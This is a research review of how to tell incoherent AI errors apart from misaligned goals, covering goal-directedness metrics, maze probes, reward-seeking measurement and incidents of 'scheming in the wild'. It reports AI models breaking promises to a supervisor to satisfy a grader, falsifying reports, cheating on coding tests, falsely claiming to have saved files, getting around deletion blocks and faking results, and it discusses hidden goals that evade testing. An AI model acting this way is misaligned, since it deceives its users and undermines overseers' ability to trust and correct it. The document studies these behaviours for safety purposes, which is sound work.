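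Another possibility is that the model loses sight of something it read earlier. In *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong writer describes coding agents that understand a feature when the user first explains it, then get lost in later requirements and build something that does not solve the problem. The writer predicts that this explains most of the scatter in long runs, and says the model's values are fine in such cases. Defenders of the paper can argue that if misaligned goals also stopped influencing behavior halfway through a task, they would be too unstable to reliably guide a plan lasting thousands of steps. That is probably the best use of the length finding, but it concerns how well models can hold on to *any* goal, and developers are trying to fix that weakness so that agents can finish their users' tasks.

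### Extending the trend to more capable systems

Sohl-Dickstein's forecast that smarter models will make more scattered errors depends on people giving them longer tasks. The paper's plot of error-incoherence against reasoning length on GPQA is some support for this forecast. Qwen3 models of every size fell on nearly the same line, even though the larger ones were more accurate. On those questions, reasoning length mattered more for error-incoherence than the model's ability did.

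Other work supports the view that capability alone does not bring consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found only small gains in reliability across 24 months of releases. If a model succeeds on task *t* in a share *p<sub>t</sub>* of its runs, their measure of consistent outcomes over *T* tasks is

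$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task that the model passes in 90% of runs and one that it passes in 10% both score 0.64, while a task that it passes half the time scores 0. Because the measure treats repeated success and repeated failure alike, it avoids the problem that higher accuracy alone can raise error-incoherence. However, the overall reliability score also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well a model can predict its own failures, so the small gains in that score don't reflect variance alone.

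*ResearchGym* (2026) reports high variance between runs when an agent attempts long AI research tasks, and links this to the hot-mess results. The agent beat the baseline it was given in only 1 of 15 runs, so nearly all of its error is bias if the target is to beat the baseline. Much more of the error could be variance if the target is a particular score. A trend in the share of error due to variance can therefore depend on choices such as which target is used.

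RobertM objected that the forecast extends trend lines from tiny models to superintelligent ones, and then uses those lines to infer how superintelligent systems think. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* raises a similar objection, pointing out that the well-defined targets in the study are benchmark labels. Sohl-Dickstein trusts such measurements more than thought experiments, and the record of scaling laws gives him a reason to trust smooth curves for total error. That record is much less useful for predicting the ratio of two parts of the error, because a small part that does not shrink can eventually make up most of it.

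Suppose, again with invented numbers, that squared bias starts at 0.9 and falls tenfold whenever models grow tenfold, while variance starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold only when they grow a hundredfold. The last column adds a constant bias of 0.001.

| Model size | Error-incoherence, all bias shrinks | Error-incoherence, 0.001 of bias remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
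| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The two columns would be hard to tell apart in noisy data up to a hundredfold increase in size, about the range the synthetic models covered. Beyond that, they separate completely. A persistent misaligned goal that affected a small share of outcomes would behave like the last column. Hägele and colleagues already expect this pattern from badly specified training objectives. A goal that nobody trained the model to have could leave the same small remainder, and the curves measured so far do not extend far enough to rule it out.

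## Tests that would separate the explanations

Longer curves could show whether part of the error stops shrinking, but not why. To find a cause, researchers can change one thing about a task, run it many times before and after the change, and compare the errors. The table lists what six explanations of a model's failures predict for five such changes.

| Explanation | Supply a missing fact | Allow more computation | Change the stakes or horizon | Clarify the instruction | Knock the agent off course |
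|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain world model | Errors that depend on the fact stop | Little change | Gathers more evidence when more is at stake | Little change | Heads back to where it believes the goal is |
| Limited computation | Fewer errors if the fact saves work | Scatter shrinks | Thinks longer when more is at stake | Little change | Tries to recover, with new slips |
| Exploration | Explores less, having less to learn | Little change | Explores less when few choices remain | Little change | Tries again, perhaps by another route |
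| Indifference or ambiguity | Little change | Little change | An indifferent agent settles once one option pays more | Scatter disappears | Returns to the goal as it understands it |
| Misaligned goal | Pursues the wrong result more effectively | Pursues the wrong result more effectively | Errs more where its goal has more to gain | Errors continue, unless it is hiding the goal | Returns to the wrong course |
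| No stable goal | No consistent change | Scatter remains | No consistent change | Scatter remains | Drifts somewhere new |

Earlier experiments cover some of these columns. The horizon task varies how many choices remain, the neutral option and the shutdown case make the instruction clearer, and averaging many answers is one way to allow more computation.

The predictions are rough, and most single results fit more than one row. If a clearer instruction ends the errors, ambiguity is the obvious explanation, but a system with a hidden goal might also comply while it thinks someone is watching. Supplying a fact helps distinguish a false belief from a wrong aim. If an agent keeps paying a supplier's old account because it doesn't know the supplier has changed banks, telling it should fix the problem. If it wants the money to go to the old account, telling it will at most lead it to hide the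 payments better.

Comparisons also need many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 30 runs before a change and 24 of 30 after it. Even if the change had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. With 60 successes in 100 runs before and 80 in 100 after, such a gap would appear only about 0.2% of the time.

### Restating the context before a decision

In a long run, an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. Another proposed test is to return to failed runs, restate the relevant facts and instructions just before the decision, and let the agent continue. If it now acts correctly, it probably had the right aim but had lost track of what it knew. In the runs that still fail, researchers would give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, since it may never have learned of the danger. Failures that persist after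 both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The proposal includes a prediction that few failures would persist, but no data.

The reminder test needs a control, because scattered failures often disappear when a run is repeated. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly in 30% of continuations from a certain point. If researchers restart the failed runs from just before the choice, about 70% will come out right without a reminder. They would therefore have to compare the reminder with an irrelevant passage of the same length. A reminder might also alert the agent that someone is checking this decision, so a system with a hidden goal could pass the test.

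### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Several rows of the table are hard to tell apart without knowing what the agent could have done if it had tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that compares an agent with its own abilities instead of with perfection. They define *goal-directedness* as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

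$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual return}-\text{random return}}{\text{best return with the agent's own abilities}-\text{random return}}$$

The return is the agent's average score on the task. An agent has a GD of 1 if it fully uses its abilities and 0 if it does no better than random choice. A value above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities.

For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 15 and 14 cm, so random choice gives an average of 15.33 cm. The agent can measure the blocks, but the measurements are noisy. If it measured as carefully as it can, it would build the tallest tower in 95% of runs and the next tallest in the rest, for an average of 16.9 cm. In fact it measures hastily and builds the three towers in 70%, 20% and 10% of runs, for an average of 16.3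 cm. Then

$$\text{GD}=\frac{16.3-15.33}{16.9-15.33}\approx 0.62$$

A second agent builds the same towers equally often, but it is bad at combining measurements, so 16.3 cm is the best it can manage and its GD is 1. The two agents make identical errors and have the same error-incoherence, 0.77 by squared distance, but only the first could have done better by trying harder.

To estimate the best return, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the height of the resulting tower.

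The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to identify the tallest possible two-block tower from noisy height measurements. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the other two, the model also had to move the blocks, knowing their heights in one task but not the other. To make moving the blocks harder, the researchers gave each action a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

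Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The shortfall was most noticeable when a task required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The longer text in larger tasks did not explain the drop.

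The team also asked models to build a 15-block tower that collapsed partway through, and checked whether they started again. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher GD were generally more inclined to rebuild. In another test, the team told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its estimated best.

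A GD below 1 does not show that a model lacks a goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that balanced those aims against building the tower would take fewer measurements. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a hidden goal could reach 1 by doing its assigned work well.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD reflects the model as well as the task. But every task involved blocks, and the team ran the tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now several generations old. The team could not systematically test reasoning models, the kind that Hägele and colleagues studied, because those models frequently invented the environment's replies.

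### Whether mistakes fit the agent's own map

An agent that uses its abilities fully can still choose badly if it misunderstands its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined this possibility in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model mazes printed as text and asked it to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one move at a time. The model saw the whole maze at every step. The 300 mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no inner walls to so many that no path formed a loop. The team ran the model ten times on each maze.

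About 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. With no inner walls, 100% were optimal, and with the most walls, 67% were. The model's choices also varied more from run to run in harder mazes. Since the goal was always in view and the instruction never changed, difficulty explains the extra variation more naturally than a weaker goal does.

The team then reflected, rotated, and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's success or accuracy (for accuracy, p = 0.78 for reflection and 0.84 for rotation).

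This counts somewhat against a fixed habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. But the test measures an overall rise or fall in accuracy across all the mazes. If the goal was as often to the left of the start as to the right, a rightward habit would help in some of the original mazes and in the mirror images of the others, so the differences would cancel out. Measuring the size of the change in accuracy for each maze, whether up or down, would detect such a habit better.

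Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves in these mazes were suboptimal, and 75% of those headed towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

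These rare errors seem to share a direction, toward the key, although the team doesn't report how many wrong moves would go that way by chance. The team suspects that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how to use keys and doors even when the maze had no door.

Behavior alone cannot show how the model represented the maze, so the team trained classifiers, known as *probes*, on its internal activity. For each square, a probe used the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, to predict whether the square was a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. A probe that could detect nonlinear patterns was right about 70% of the time, with a peak of 75.7% on 11-by-11 mazes. A simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on mazes of that size.

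The decoded maps were blurry and often missed walls, but their estimated positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. After the model had reasoned, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The team thinks reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze towards choosing a move.

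Using the decoded maps, researchers can judge the model's moves against its apparent beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

That is plausible, but the 57.9% should also be compared with a baseline. In open areas, two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route, so a move that is wrong on the real maze would often be right on a randomly altered map. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves were optimal on the real maze (about 87%) than on the decoded one (82.5%). The decoded maps matched the moves better when the team allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but adding candidates makes any move more likely to count as correct.

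It is also unclear whether the model uses the map the probe finds. The team replaced the activity in one layer of the model with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal had moved. In 456 attempts, this never changed the model's move. Replacing the activity in every layer did change it, but that comes close to showing the model the other maze.

The team had also planned to use mazes partly hidden by fog, where an agent has to remember what it has seen. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model, both kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. The team left these mazes for later work because they could not tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or of goal-directedness.

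### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test for a misaligned goal more directly if they have a particular goal in mind. One candidate is *reward-seeking*, in which a model does what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, points out that a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The team therefore made models believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what other people want.

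They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style, *f*, and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, then

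$$\text{Grader gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite})-R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{users want } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The team needed the two preferences to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that the documents might simply make the style more salient. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because models sometimes recognized a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

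To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favored the grader. The team attributes this to incomplete training, because the original model already favored the grader.

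They then applied the method to four checkpoints, saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any preference in the documents.

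In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
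|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders would consider a broken promise a failure, reasoned that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, and broke the promise. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

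Error-incoherence could easily miss this pattern. Suppose each checkpoint guessed what the grader wanted and held each of the two beliefs in half of its runs. The early checkpoint would break its promise in 32% of runs and the late one in 48%. With honesty as the target, their error-incoherence by squared distance would be 0.68 and 0.52. More than half of the late checkpoint's error would be variance, even though its belief about the grader would explain most of the difference between its runs. An observer who couldn't see those beliefs might conclude that the checkpoint had no settled aim.

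The method also detected a change in models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

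The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The added training might have changed more than the models' beliefs, and the models did not always recall the documents in complex tasks. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model is not a reward-seeker or that it failed to apply what it had learned. The measure also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues compared only a few named parties, so some other aim could influence the model more than any of them.

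### What behavior cannot settle

All these tests require researchers to predict how an agent with a certain goal would respond to a change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far observers can do this when they cannot see the agent's world model. The paper makes three generous assumptions: the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, it correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it, and the observers know what it is trying to maximize.

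Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed data, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. They construct two world models that fit the existing data equally well. In the first, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The system would choose B if it held the first model and A if it held the second, and no amount of data from the old patients could show which one it holds.

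They also work out when a prediction is possible. If the outcome is either good or bad, the system must expect B's success rate among the new patients to exceed A's by at least

$$P_B(\text{healthy pressure, good outcome})+P_A(\text{healthy pressure, bad outcome})-1$$

where the subscript is the treatment and the probabilities come from the old patients. In the example this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which leaves the choice open. If most of the old patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.6, the result would be 0.4. Observers could then be sure that the system would choose B.

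More resampling in the old setting would only make the estimates of those probabilities more precise. The example also shows how a difference in beliefs could be mistaken for a bad goal. If the system chose A for the new patients, an observer who assumed the first world model might think the system was trying to harm them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as doing everything possible to find cheese. It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In their view, a measurement shows how well a researcher's model fits the system, not a property of the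 system itself.

They are also skeptical about finding goals inside a system, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that classifiers could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem, because they read the activity of one model as it processed a maze and could check each result against the maze itself.

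Researchers don't need to choose between two descriptions of a goal if both predict the same behavior in every situation that matters for safety. If the predictions differ, researchers can test which is right, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. But their argument makes it much harder to show that a system has no stable goal *of any kind*, because each test covers only the goals that someone thought to specify.

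### Scheming or malfunction in real incidents

Outside the laboratory, people often have only one run to examine. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that seemed to be scheming. From nearly 3.4 million posts, they identified 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319. They note that the increase could reflect changes in the systems' behavior, wider use of AI agents, or more people reporting what they saw.

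A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each post out of 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. An incident needed a score of at least 5, which meant that scheming or related behavior seemed more plausible than a mundane explanation. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. Two expert reviewers scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial, but experts could still disagree about individual cases.

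Some of the incidents fit several rows of the table of predictions. In one, an AI agent told a user that it had saved files to disk, and confirmed this when the user asked twice, but it had kept them only in its working context. It may have been deceiving the user, or it may have believed it had saved them. In another, an agent found a way around a block on deleting files. It may have cared more about finishing its task than about the restriction, or misunderstood what the restriction covered.

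A model's later explanation of its behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. One agent said it had faked the results of a repair "so you'd stop being angry", but a model can produce a plausible motive whatever the real cause.

A screenshot also cannot show whether the system would do the same thing again. A company with complete logs could find out by restoring the agent's state just before the act and running it many times. For the unsaved files, it could also show the agent a directory listing without them. An agent that had made an honest mistake should then correct itself, while one that already knew the files were missing would learn nothing new and should give the same answer. The company would have to make clear to the agent that no one else could see the listing, because a deceptive agent might otherwise confess for fear of being caught.
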